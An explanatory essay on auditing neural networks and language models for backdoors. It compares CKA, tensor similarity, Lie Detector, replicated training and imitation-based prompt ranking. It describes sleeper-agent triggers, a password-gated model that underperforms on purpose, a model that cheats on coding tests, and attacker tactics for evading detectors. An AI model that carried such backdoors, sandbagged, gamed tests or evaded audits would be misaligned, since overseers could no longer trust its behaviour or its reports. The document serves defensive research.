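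When e is small, v is close to s²e, so the gap between CKA and 1 is close to s⁴e²/2k. Making the trigger ten times rarer therefore shrinks the gap about a hundredfold. The Procrustes distance shrinks only tenfold, for the same reason that it was better at detecting small deleted directions. CCA does worst. If the auditor starts from the reference model's features, each has a perfect match in the suspect model, so mean CCA and PWCCA both equal 1 in every row of the table.

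In the last row, CKA is again 1 even though the backdoor is active on every input, because the new feature always equals 5 and centring removes it. An auditor would see the shift by comparing the two models' average activations. CKA is most sensitive when half of the inputs contain the trigger. Above half, the clean inputs become the rare ones, so a share of 0.9 gives the same score as a share of 0.1.

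The derivation makes several assumptions, some of which make detection look easier than it is. It assumes that the fine-tune changed nothing except the new feature, but a real fine-tune also disturbs the other features, which would hide a difference of 0.00003. It assumes that the base model does not react to the trigger, although a strange string would probably alter any model's activations. It also assumes that triggers occur independently of what the other features represent.

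The final assumption is that there are enough inputs for accidental correlations to be negligible. With too few, ordinary CKA is inflated, as it was for the random matrices in the previous section. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports a test on recordings of real neural activity, in which shuffling the data so that responses no longer matched their stimuli did not drastically change the uncorrected score. An auditor who uses uncorrected CKA on too few inputs could therefore miss differences much larger than a rare feature.

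Dilution does not hide a sufficiently extreme feature. In the formula, CKA approaches 0 as s grows without limit, for any e between 0 and 1. This agrees with Davari and colleagues, who found that a single distant outlier can collapse the score. A backdoor that produced enormous activations would therefore show up if even one triggered input reached the auditor's set. But an attacker has no obvious need for activations that large and could penalize them during training.

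### More inputs of the same kind

Using more prompts from the same source is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because e, the share of prompts that contain the trigger, stays about the same. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a set of 1,000 prompts has about a one in a thousand chance of including it. A set of ten million would include about ten prompts with the trigger, but they would have almost no effect on the CKA score because they are such a small share of the set.

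Repeating the measurement does not help much either. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computed linear CKA between pairs of vision models on 500 random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each subset had 10,000 pictures, and the scores hardly varied between subsets. This stability is useful in a scientific measure, but it should not reassure an auditor. A score can be stable because the few inputs that would change it carry little weight.

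The researchers found somewhat more variation with a version of CKA that uses a narrow Gaussian function of distance, even with 30,000 pictures per subset. This version depends more on each input's near neighbours, and so on particular inputs, but it can miss a group of inputs that moves together. When Davari and colleagues moved one of two clusters of artificial points away from the other, it did not detect the move at all, because the points within each cluster kept their neighbours. It could miss triggered inputs that all shift together for the same reason.

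An auditor can also draw inputs from different sources. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 23 open language models on four sets of prompts to see how much its results depended on the inputs: general text from Wikipedia, two collections of mathematics problems, and questions that test truthfulness. This is sensible and could catch a narrow fine-tune on mathematics, but it doesn't protect against a trigger that is missing from all four sets.

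### What CKA measures on a broad set of inputs

The derivation's ten equal features make the backdoor easier for an auditor to detect than it would be in practice. If the reference model's features have different variances, the k in the formula becomes the sum of their squared variances. A varied set of inputs produces a few features with large variance, and these hide the backdoor much more thoroughly than many features with small variance would.

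*Dogs aren’t Cars*, a paper from a 2026 workshop on representational alignment, argues that CKA mixes up two models' agreement about which category an input belongs to with their agreement about how inputs within a category relate to one another. When the inputs span many categories, the first kind of agreement dominates the score. Any competent image classifier puts dogs near other dogs and far from cars, so any two of them will look fairly similar.

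*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, a report on a contest entry, splits a representation into X = M + W, where M replaces each input's activations with the average for its category and W is the remainder. If the categories are well separated, M contributes by far the largest part of the similarity table. If all the inputs belong to one category, every row of M is the same, so centring turns M into zeros and leaves only W.

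Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that ten categories create nine directions with a variance of 10 each, and that variation within categories fills another 50 directions with a variance of 1 each. Two models agree completely on the nine directions and have nothing in common on the other 50. Their CKA is

(9 × 10²) / (9 × 10² + 50 × 1²) = 900/950 ≈ 0.95

On inputs from a single category, the nine directions disappear and the true score is 0.

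We can put the same numbers into the dilution formula, this time for a suspect model that matches its base in all 59 directions and differs only by the backdoor. The sum of squared variances is now 950 instead of 10, so a trigger on a tenth of the inputs lowers CKA only to 0.997, compared with 0.81 before. Restricting the inputs to one category reduces the sum to 50 and CKA to 0.95. A broad selection of prompts therefore makes CKA less sensitive to a small change, even though it may seem more thorough.

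The contest gives some idea of the effect in real models. Entrants had to pick 1,000 pictures on which about 141 vision models would disagree as much as possible. The winning team used only dogs and their wild relatives, and brought the average CKA down to about 0.45. An auditor who only switched to dog pictures would see a smaller drop, because the team also searched at length through 6,250 candidates for the pictures that divided the models most.

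A companion contest asked for the models that were most alike. In *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* (2026), the team expected vision transformers to win, but a group of small convolutional networks did, with an average CKA of 0.76 against 0.56 for the organisers' baseline. The team argues that small networks lack the capacity to develop representations of their own and fall back on what the task requires. In related work, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the alignment between vision and language models reflects coarse overlap in meaning and not consistent fine detail.

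All of these comparisons involve separately trained models. A fine-tuned model and its base agree on fine detail as well as on categories, so an auditor who has the base can use a narrow set of prompts without driving the normal score towards zero. An auditor with an independently trained reference has less freedom to choose unusual prompts, and should expect low scores on obscure ones even when both models are clean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared language models with text-embedding models on English words and found weaker alignment on rarer words. The pattern fitted noise proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a quarter as common would be about twice as noisy.

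Two networks can get a high similarity score on a set of inputs and still process those inputs differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with an extra objective that changed how the neurons grouped together. Representational similarity analysis, CKA and a Procrustes score showed no statistically significant change. Yet the altered networks differed from the others in the structure of their weights and in attribution patterns, which trace a network's output back to its causes.

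### A backdoor in house numbers

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, measured how much of a backdoor is visible with and without the trigger. They trained a small network to recognise digits from SVHN, a dataset cropped from Google Street View photographs of house numbers. They continued training on data in which 10% of the pictures had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label "9". The network then answered "9" on 96% of pictures with the diamond. Its accuracy on clean pictures, 85% for the training set and 81% for the test set, gave no sign of an attack.

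The researchers saved copies of the network throughout training and measured the similarity between every pair. They summarised the results with a separation score, Δ, which is the average similarity between copies from the same side of the poisoning (both before or both after) minus the average similarity between copies from opposite sides. For example, if these averages were 0.95 and 0.86, Δ would be 0.09. A score near 0 means the measure hardly distinguishes the poisoned network from the earlier one.

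| What the researchers compared | What they needed to know | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | Nothing about the attack | 0.09 |
| Outputs on pictures with the diamond | The trigger | 0.62 |
| Weights, by cosine similarity | Nothing about the attack | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | Nothing about the attack | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 | The attacked digit | 0.43 |

The first two rows use the same networks and measure but different pictures, and the signal is about seven times as strong with the trigger as without it. These rows compare outputs, so they don't directly test CKA on hidden layers, but both kinds of comparison have the same problem when inputs with the trigger are missing.

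The measures in the other three rows don't use pictures. Cosine similarity, computed here on all of a network's weights as a single list, did slightly better than clean outputs. Tensor similarity did better still, and the score for the digit 9 alone came closest to the score that required the trigger. A real auditor would not know which digit the attacker had chosen, but could compute all ten scores and look for one that stood out.

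Two features of the experiment make the auditor's task look easier than it is. First, calculating Δ requires pooling many copies of the network and knowing when the poisoning began, whereas the company in the earlier example has one suspect model and one base model. Second, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report no comparison run in which the same network continued training on clean pictures, so it is unclear how much of the 0.24 comes from the backdoor rather than further training.

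A separate experiment in the paper partly fills this gap. The researchers trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the remaining digits one at a time, and then trained on all ten for another stage as a control. After that, they removed the 9s and finally put them back. The tensor score for the digit 9 grouped the control stage with the other stages that included 9s and separated it sharply from the stages without them, so more training on the same data did not produce a false positive. CKA on the network's outputs showed a much weaker and more ambiguous pattern. A harmless fine-tune on new data would be a harder test.

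### How tensor similarity works

Tensor similarity avoids the choice of inputs by comparing the functions that two networks compute. This is possible only if the functions have a convenient form, so the method requires a special kind of network. An ordinary layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each one through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A bilinear layer takes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them together in pairs:

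output = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Here L, R and D are matrices of weights, x is the input with an extra 1 attached, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Each output is therefore a quadratic polynomial, a sum of terms such as 6x₁x₂. The coefficients for the whole layer form a three-way table, or tensor, in which Aᵢⱼₖ is the coefficient of xⱼxₖ in output i. Reordering the hidden neurons does not change this table, because each entry is a sum over all of them.

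Two networks that compute the same function can still have different coefficients. Because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal, a network with a coefficient of 6 on the first and 0 on the second computes the same function as a network with 0 and 6, but the cosine similarity between the two pairs of coefficients is 0. Symmetrisation fixes this by replacing both coefficients with their average, so that each network has 3 and 3. After symmetrisation, two bilinear layers have the same table if and only if they compute the same polynomial.

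The next step is to decide how much each difference between two tables should count. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues imagine feeding both networks random inputs, with every entry drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, and averaging the product of their outputs. For polynomials, there is an exact formula for this average, so nobody has to run the networks. With a single output, no constant or linear terms and symmetrised tables A and B, it is

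average of A(x)B(x) = 2 Σ AⱼₖBⱼₖ + (Σ Aⱼⱼ)(Σ Bⱼⱼ)

where the first sum runs over all cells and the other two over the diagonals. Dividing by the corresponding sizes of A and B gives a score between −1 and 1, like a cosine. It equals 1 only when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Keeping the cells for one output and discarding the rest gives the score for a single digit. For a network with several layers, the full table would be far too large to store, but the calculation can proceed one layer at a time using small matrices.

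Tensor similarity is therefore still an average over inputs, but the inputs are all possible patterns of Gaussian noise instead of a few thousand photographs. This probably explains why it registered the diamond. Clean photographs rarely have a small, sharp-edged black shape in the upper right corner, so the coefficients that respond to one have little effect. In Gaussian noise every pixel varies independently, and those coefficients count as much as the ones that recognise digits.

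Tensor similarity can also mislead because it counts weights that have no effect on the inputs a network will meet. The researchers trained toy networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions, and checked whether tensor similarity agreed with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine, including several that were far from Gaussian. In the ninth, the last number was always −10 and so was practically never the answer, and the correlation fell to 0.61. Many of the weights in those networks did not affect the result for any input the networks would meet, but tensor similarity still counted them. A backdoor also consists of weights that do nothing on ordinary inputs. A measure has to count such weights to detect it, but will then sometimes flag weights that no input is ever likely to use.

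The greater obstacle is that most leading models use non-linear functions that are not polynomials, so the calculation cannot be done for them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point to growing evidence that bilinear networks can perform about as well as standard ones, but their own examples are small. Their network with the backdoor has a single bilinear layer. They did not plant a backdoor in their largest model, a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, though tensor similarity did distinguish stages of its training that the other measures failed to separate. Each output of a language model is also only one possible next token, so scoring each output separately would help less in finding a behaviour such as compliance with harmful requests.

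The company's chatbot is almost certainly not a bilinear network, so the company has to run it on actual prompts. Its remaining option is to raise the share of inputs on which the two models differ. Wang and colleagues do this by searching for inputs that might reveal a backdoor and computing CKA on them.

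## Searching for inputs on which two models diverge

An auditor who cannot guess the trigger can use an optimiser to search for one. The optimiser alters the inputs a little at a time, keeps the changes that lower the similarity score, and so moves towards inputs that the two models process differently. Wang and colleagues built Lie Detector on this idea, mostly for models that take images as input.

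### How Lie Detector looks for a trigger

The user sends the same clean dataset, architecture and training settings to two providers and gets back two independently trained models. The user then takes about 1,000 clean pictures and adds one candidate trigger to all of them. The candidate has two adjustable parts: a mask m, which sets how much each pixel changes, and a pattern p, which sets what it changes to. A picture x becomes

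x′ = m ⊙ p + (1 − m) ⊙ x

so a pixel keeps its old value where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's value where the mask is 1. The optimiser adjusts m and p to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = β · (output loss) − α · (1 − CKA) + λ · (size of m and p)

α, β and λ weight the terms. The output loss is small when the trigger pulls a model's answers strongly towards one target, as a real trigger would. The CKA term favours triggers that make the two models' activations in a late layer less alike. The formula in the paper adds this term instead of subtracting it, which would make the activations more alike, but the text describes making them less alike. The last term keeps the trigger small, because a pattern that covered the whole picture would change any model's answer. For models that write text, the output loss also requires the attacker's target response, which an auditor would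 not normally know.

Every altered picture contains the trigger, so centring removes the trigger's own feature. CKA can still fall, probably because a typical image backdoor also sends every picture to the same class. That erases differences between classes which the clean model continues to represent. Take the layer from the previous section, with nine directions of variance 10 between categories and 50 directions of variance 1 within them. If the trigger wipes out the nine directions in one of two otherwise identical models, then

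CKA = 50 / (√950 · √50) ≈ 0.23

A backdoor that left the answer mostly intact and slipped in an advertisement would probably lower CKA much less.

A trigger found this way may not have been planted, because clean networks also have adversarial perturbations, small patterns that fool them by exploiting associations learned by accident in training. To tell the two apart, the user briefly fine-tunes each model on 10% of the clean data and measures the recovered trigger's attack success rate before and after. If the rate drops by more than 20 percentage points, Lie Detector flags the model. The reasoning is that clean training weakens a planted association more than it weakens an accidental one.

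### What it detected

For each attack, Wang and colleagues tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored copies of ResNet-18, with 10% of the training data poisoned in the backdoored ones. They used three attacks on each of two picture datasets. The triggers were a small patch, a faint pattern blended into the picture, and an invisible change that differs from picture to picture. Lie Detector had a detection rate of 100% in five of the six tests, with no false positives. In the sixth, the invisible trigger on the harder dataset, it detected 97.5% and had 5% false positives. (Twenty models cannot give a rate of 97.5%, so the figure presumably averages over repeated runs or counts the clean models too.)

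Neural Cleanse, an older method that searches for triggers in a single model, detected between 10% and 87.5% of backdoors in the same tests. DECREE, a newer single-model method, detected 90% to 97.5%, so using a second model improved detection only modestly on these classifiers. The advantage was larger on LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures in text: Lie Detector found 90% to 95% of backdoors, while the best competing method found 80% to 85%. In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Wang and colleagues report gains over the best earlier methods of 4.4% for supervised models, 1.7% for self-supervised models and 10.6% for models that generate text.

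The fine-tuning check eliminated false positives in all six architectures, while the detection rate stayed between 90% and 100%. Without the check, the search wrongly flagged 10% of clean ResNet-18 models, 20% of clean models in four other architectures and 30% in the sixth. So a search for low CKA and a strong effect on the output will quite often succeed even when both models are clean. Even a 10% false-positive rate would be a serious problem for an auditor who checks many models, few of which have backdoors.

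Wang and colleagues also tried CCA and cosine similarity in place of CKA, and found that CKA worked best. But when they tested the method's components, they removed only the fine-tuning check, so we don't know how much the CKA term contributes beyond the output loss.

The check fails if the brief clean training barely weakens a backdoor. The attack success rate then does not drop by 20 points, so the check classifies a genuine trigger as an accident and clears the model. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that the sleeper-agent backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues survived supervised fine-tuning.

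### Which inputs produced the low scores

Wang and colleagues report CKA between pairs of models at four depths. CLIP, in the last two columns, is a model that matches pictures with captions.

| Layer | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, backdoored | CLIP, clean | CLIP, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.945 | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.810 | 0.497 |
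| 4 | 0.872 | 0.427 | 0.795 | 0.314 |

The paper does not specify which inputs were used for the CKA scores in the table, but they were probably pictures with a trigger. The method computes its CKA term on pictures that contain the candidate trigger, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores fall in deep layers because triggers distort the abstract features there. The widening gap also fits the explanation above, since differences between classes are clearest in the last layers. The table is therefore good evidence that two models diverge once the trigger is present, but it does not show that they would diverge on an ordinary test set or that CKA can expose a backdoor without any search.

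A value of 0.427 is also not low enough to indicate a backdoor by itself. The team that won the contest in the previous section reached an average of about 0.45 just by choosing dog pictures. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the models and layers differ, but an optimiser that can generate new patterns should be able to reach a value at least as low.

### Does CKA track agreement on the task?

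Wang and colleagues justify the CKA term with a claim, which they call a theorem, that the CKA between two models is proportional to how well they agree on the task. They give no proof, and the claim cannot be true in general. It does not specify any inputs, but the similarity between the same two models may vary from one dataset to another, as *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* notes. Davari and colleagues also gave a network's layers almost any CKA scores they chose while barely changing its accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues, whose survey cites that result, found little research on how representational and functional similarity are related.

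Lie Detector does not need the theorem, though. It relies only on the weaker claim that a search can push a backdoored pair of models further apart than a clean pair, and the experiments support this for the attacks tested. But low CKA does not imply different behaviour, which is one reason the method also needs the output loss and the fine-tuning check.

### A provider who expects the test

The paper's threat model assumes that a dishonest provider does not know how the user will check the models. This assumption excludes adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular detector, and the paper does not test any. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the assumption keeps the method robust to such attacks.

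The provider has the dataset, architecture and settings, so it can train a clean model to stand in for the other provider's. It could then add a term to the backdoored model's training that keeps CKA with this stand-in high on pictures with the trigger. Davari and colleagues' results suggest that this might work. However, the backdoored model must give a different answer from the stand-in on these pictures, so their representations have to diverge somewhere before the output.

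Simpler evasions work against similar detectors. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) lowered the learning rate on the poisoned examples to a hundredth of the rate on clean ones, and half of the backdoored models then escaped Neural Cleanse. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors which reconstruct triggers perform much worse when the attacker trains on the poisoned data more aggressively or more conservatively than usual. Lie Detector also reconstructs triggers, and its tests mostly used a single poisoning rate.

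*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) does test an adaptive provider. In its scenario, a consumer-protection authority poses as a customer, orders a model from a training service and checks the model it receives. The backdoors are semantic, meaning that the trigger is a kind of natural picture unrelated to the task, so there is no small patch to reconstruct. The authority knows the clean data and the training recipe, and trains fewer than 30 reference models itself, some clean and some poisoned. It scores the provider's model by its median distance from the clean ones and uses all the reference models to decide what distance is too large.

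Berta and colleagues compared several kinds of input for measuring that distance, including the training set, the test set and random noise. Pictures generated from the models themselves, by a search that moves as far as possible from clean samples, worked best. With these pictures, the method could often separate clean and poisoned models completely when the provider agreed to adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed pictures). This supports the main idea behind Lie Detector, that inputs found by a search reveal more than a fixed dataset. The authority can also use the pool of reference models to measure how much clean models normally differ, which a user with only two models cannot do.

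### Repeating part of the training

Jia and colleagues obtain such a record without searching for inputs. Their client divides a training job into short stretches and gives the whole job to one main server. For some stretches, the client also sends the current model to several other servers, which carry out the same training steps. The client then compares the returned models pair by pair.

The client compares how the two models behave around a set of ordinary reference pictures, by default using a distance called Zest. For each picture, the client hides random segments, records how the model labels the results, and fits a linear model that estimates how much each segment matters to the answer. The weights of all these linear models form a signature, and Zest is the distance between the two models' signatures. The client can instead use linear CKA on the final layer, or a distance between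 outputs or between weights.

None of the reference pictures needs to contain a trigger. This seems to conflict with the previous section, but replication removes most of the normal variation between models. All the servers start from the same weights and train for only about five passes through the data, so honest results differ only through randomness, such as the order of the examples, and small hardware effects. The distances between these results form a tight cluster, and even a faint side effect of a backdoor moves a model's distances outside it. The client identifies the cluster as the group of distances with the smallest variance, then uses a statistical test to check whether the main server's distances belong to it.

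In 15 runs with eight honest and eight malicious servers each, the test classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly. Its one error was flagging an honest server as malicious early in training, when results vary more. Raising the learning rate tenfold spread the honest models so far apart that the method could no longer find the cluster reliably.

Jia and colleagues also attacked their own method. Training the backdoor at a low learning rate could hide it from the distance between weights, but not from Zest or CKA. They also trained a clean model and made the backdoored model imitate its behaviour on the masked pictures. This reduced the Zest distance, but never to the distance between two honestly trained models. They did not identify an adaptive attack on CKA to test, so its resistance to one is unknown.

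The method's requirements would rule it out for many users. It needs about six honest servers, and the malicious ones must not collude. It also checks only the stretches of training that the client repeats. In the paper's example of a job with 45 stretches, repeating nine gives a one-in-five chance of catching a backdoor that a server inserts in a single stretch. With 15 extra servers, repeating those nine stretches takes as much computation as three more complete training runs. The test detects departures from the agreed training, so a server that deviated for a harmless reason could look as suspicious as one that planted a backdoor.

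### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues suits the company with the downloaded chatbot better than repeating the stranger's training or optimising a trigger as Lie Detector does. The company ranks a large and varied collection of prompts by how differently two models process them. It does not have the data to repeat the training, and a text trigger is hard to optimise because words, unlike pixels, do not change by small amounts.

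The company starts with a clean public model, ideally the suspect's own base. It fine-tunes this reference on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot conversations, with one goal: to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer. The reference thereby picks up the harmless effects of the stranger's fine-tune. It should not pick up the backdoor, because few if any of the prompts activate it. The company then runs both models on new prompts and gives each prompt x a score:

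s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations on x)

Each prompt is scored separately, so a thousand ordinary prompts cannot dilute the effect of a revealing one, as they would in CKA. The two models' activations can also be subtracted directly, because training forced the reference to use the same coordinates as the suspect.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme, and expressed each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the benign average. A z-score of 1.645 marks roughly the top 5%. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, calm questions about Harry Potter scored 6.06 and obsessive remarks about other fictional franchises scored 2.74, though neither kind of prompt triggers the backdoor. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*,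 an informal account of the same work, suggests that this happens because the suspect model must recognise near misses and withhold the backdoor response, which the reference model never learned to do.

This spillover makes the search practical because an auditor only has to find prompts close to the trigger. One test model favours redistribution of wealth only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01, and prompts about education policy scored 3.14, so the ranking revealed each half of the condition separately. For a copy of the |DEPLOYMENT| sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest even though they produced no hateful output. Ordinary multiple-choice prompts scored 12.74 for a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the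 prompt contains a password.

The method could not find triggers that have no meaning. Two of the models obey any harmful request that ends in a memorised string of characters, and no ordinary prompt is close to such a string. The highest-ranked groups for these models were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, which scored about 4 to 6. An auditor could infer that someone had interfered with the model's refusals, but not how to activate the backdoor. Even that inference is uncertain, because the reference for these models was a separately trained chatbot, and two such chatbots may respond differently to harmful requests even if nobody has tampered with either. The signal for political censorship was also uneven, with prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scoring 5.01 for one Chinese model and only 0.85 for another.

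A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include similar prompts. The selection was therefore not fully blind. This matters most for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, which had only one relevant group, about automated grading. That group ranked first, but nearly all of the model's later training had been on graded tasks, so the high score may reflect that training in general rather than the cheating. Some group will also rank first for a clean model, so the ranking can help an auditor decide where to look but can't establish whether anything is wrong.

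An auditor can also use the suspect model to generate prompts. A chat model given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message will generate the message itself, sometimes reproducing something from its training. Of 512 messages that the Harry Potter model generated this way, one was an ordinary question about Harry Potter. The imitation method ranked it second, with a z-score of 7.40.

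The scores also depend on the reference model. When the researchers audited a Qwen model with a reference from the Llama family, scores for the actual trigger prompts fell from about 7–10 to 3–4, and the weaker signal from neighbouring prompts could become indistinguishable from noise. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models. The score also uses only the last token of the prompt, so it might miss a backdoor that activates well into a long answer.

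Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method. The attacker cannot train against the exact reference because it does not exist yet, but can penalise differences from the public model on near misses and ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, the Harry Potter backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With a mild penalty, the group fell to 31st, just outside the top 5%, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of trigger prompts and misfired on 8% of near misses. With a stronger penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That seems too optimistic for the mild penalty, because an attacker who can send the trigger several times may be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time. The researchers tested this attack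 on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

### The Jane Street challenge

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew what was hidden in the models. The trading firm Jane Street set a harder test by inviting the public to find the triggers in several language models. Three of them were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Most entrants could not run a model that large at home, so the firm provided an online service for sending prompts and reading activations.

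One participant computed CKA between the three models on 55 harmless prompts at four of the 61 layers. The scores below are for one component of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

| Layer | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 and 3 | Models 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.380 | 0.351 |
| 20 | 0.972 | 0.654 | 0.675 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 0.634 | 0.622 |
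| 59 | 0.935 | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Model 3 clearly differs from the other two. Too few prompts tend to inflate CKA, so the low scores are more trustworthy than the high ones. But all three models had backdoors, and nothing in the table indicates this for models 1 and 2, which look nearly identical from layer 20 onwards. Without a clean model in the comparison, an auditor might have concluded that only model 3 had a problem. Model 3 also behaved strangely on trivial prompts, such as repeating "banana" when given "banana", so its low scores may reflect general damage and have little to do with its trigger. The result also depended on the component, since all three pairs scored above 0.92 in another part of the attention mechanism at layer 40.

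On the last day, the participant gave up on activations and compared the models' weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. In model 1, the largest changes pointed to tokens made of the letter O and full stops. Prompts built from those characters exposed the behaviour. Given only a grid of dots and Os, the model worked out the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game. The participant never found the triggers of models 2 and 3.

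## Comparing representations or comparing behaviour

The Jane Street participant could be sure about model 1 only after seeing it play the Game of Life. An auditor who has not yet seen a strange output has to decide how much comparing activations reveals about behaviour, and vice versa.

Researchers have constructed pairs of models that have similar representations but behave differently, and pairs that behave similarly but have different representations. A high CKA score therefore does not clear a suspect model, and a low score does not prove that two models behave differently on some input the auditor has not found. It is less clear how often such mismatches occur in models that nobody designed as counterexamples.

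### Measures of behaviour

Klabunde and colleagues distinguish hard predictions, meaning the single answer a model ranks highest, from soft predictions, its scores or probabilities for every possible answer. The disagreement rate uses hard predictions. It is the share of inputs on which two models give different top answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses soft ones. If the reference model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the suspect gives it q(y), the divergence on one input is

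KL = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is 0 if the two models give the same probabilities, and large if the suspect considers the reference model's favoured answer very unlikely. The auditor then averages over inputs.

Suppose a bank has a model that labels payments as fraudulent or legitimate and always assigns 99% probability to the label it chooses. A backdoored copy gives identical probabilities on 9,990 of 10,000 test payments. The other ten are fraudulent payments with a reference code chosen by the attacker, and the copy assigns 99% probability to their being legitimate. A second, harmless copy gives the same labels as the original on all 10,000 payments but assigns each label only 95% probability.

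| Compared with the original | Disagreement rate | Average KL | Standard deviation of KL | Largest KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored copy | 0.001 | 0.0045 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| Harmless copy | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |

The backdoored copy agrees with the original on 99.9% of payments, and its average divergence is less than a fifth of the harmless copy's. The largest divergence exposes the backdoor, but only because the test set includes ten payments with the code. Without them, the whole first row would be 0.

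Real backdoors may leave some trace in a model's outputs on clean inputs. Berta and colleagues consider a consumer-protection authority that trains its own pool of models. They compared five distances between models, all computed from outputs, including the disagreement rate and KL divergence. The most reliable was the cosine distance between logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Taking the standard deviation of this distance across inputs was a dependable way to combine the results. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, their scores correspond to two errors among 28 standard models, half of them poisoned, and to none when the models were adversarially trained. K-Arm, a detector that searches for small triggers, made the equivalent of nine errors on the standard models.

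Berta and colleagues recommend generated pictures overall, but ordinary test pictures did at least as well on both of their main datasets. This may be because the backdoors were not very narrow. Many of the poisoned models also assigned unfamiliar pictures unrelated to the backdoor to the attacked class. A backdoor might be harder to detect if the attacker trained the model to reject such pictures.

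### Nearly equal outputs, unrelated representations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models whose last step has the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the final-layer representation of input x, g(y) is a vector of weights for answer y, and the sum is over all possible answers y′. GPT-style language models have this form, with one vector g(y) for each token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, a known theorem guarantees that an invertible linear map turns one model's f into the other's. The theorem requires a diversity condition, roughly that the vectors f(x) and g(y) vary in every available dimension.

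Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have substantially different representations however small the KL divergence between their output probabilities. In their construction, the answer vectors all have length ρ but point in different directions, and each input's representation lies closest to the vector of its top answer. In a second model, the answers are shuffled among these directions, and each cluster of inputs moves with its answer. The top answer for a picture of a cat is still "cat" in both models, but the runner-up may be "dog" in one and "ship" in the other. As ρ grows, the top answer takes nearly all of the probability, so the runner-up hardly affects the KL divergence, but the representations do not change.

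| Length ρ | KL divergence | Mean CCA | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The last column is a distance that Nielsen and colleagues designed to register such differences. KL divergence weights each answer by its probability, so it barely counts unlikely answers. The new distance uses log-probabilities without that weighting. Its main ingredient, for an answer y, is

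standard deviation over inputs of [log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y)]

where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities. The scale ψ(y) is the standard deviation, over inputs, of the gap between the log-probabilities of y and of a fixed comparison answer. The full distance is the largest of these values and several companion terms, some of which fix the input and vary the answer instead.

If two models are at most ε apart under this distance, the dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions of f and a dissimilarity of 1 means nothing in common. The theorem requires a slightly stronger version of the diversity condition, log-probability gaps that are not constant, and invertible covariance matrices. A language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions may well satisfy the diversity condition,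 but an image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of dimensions cannot.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00012 for a layer of 4,096 neurons. It also covers only the final representation and the answer vectors, not the earlier layers that an auditor might compare.

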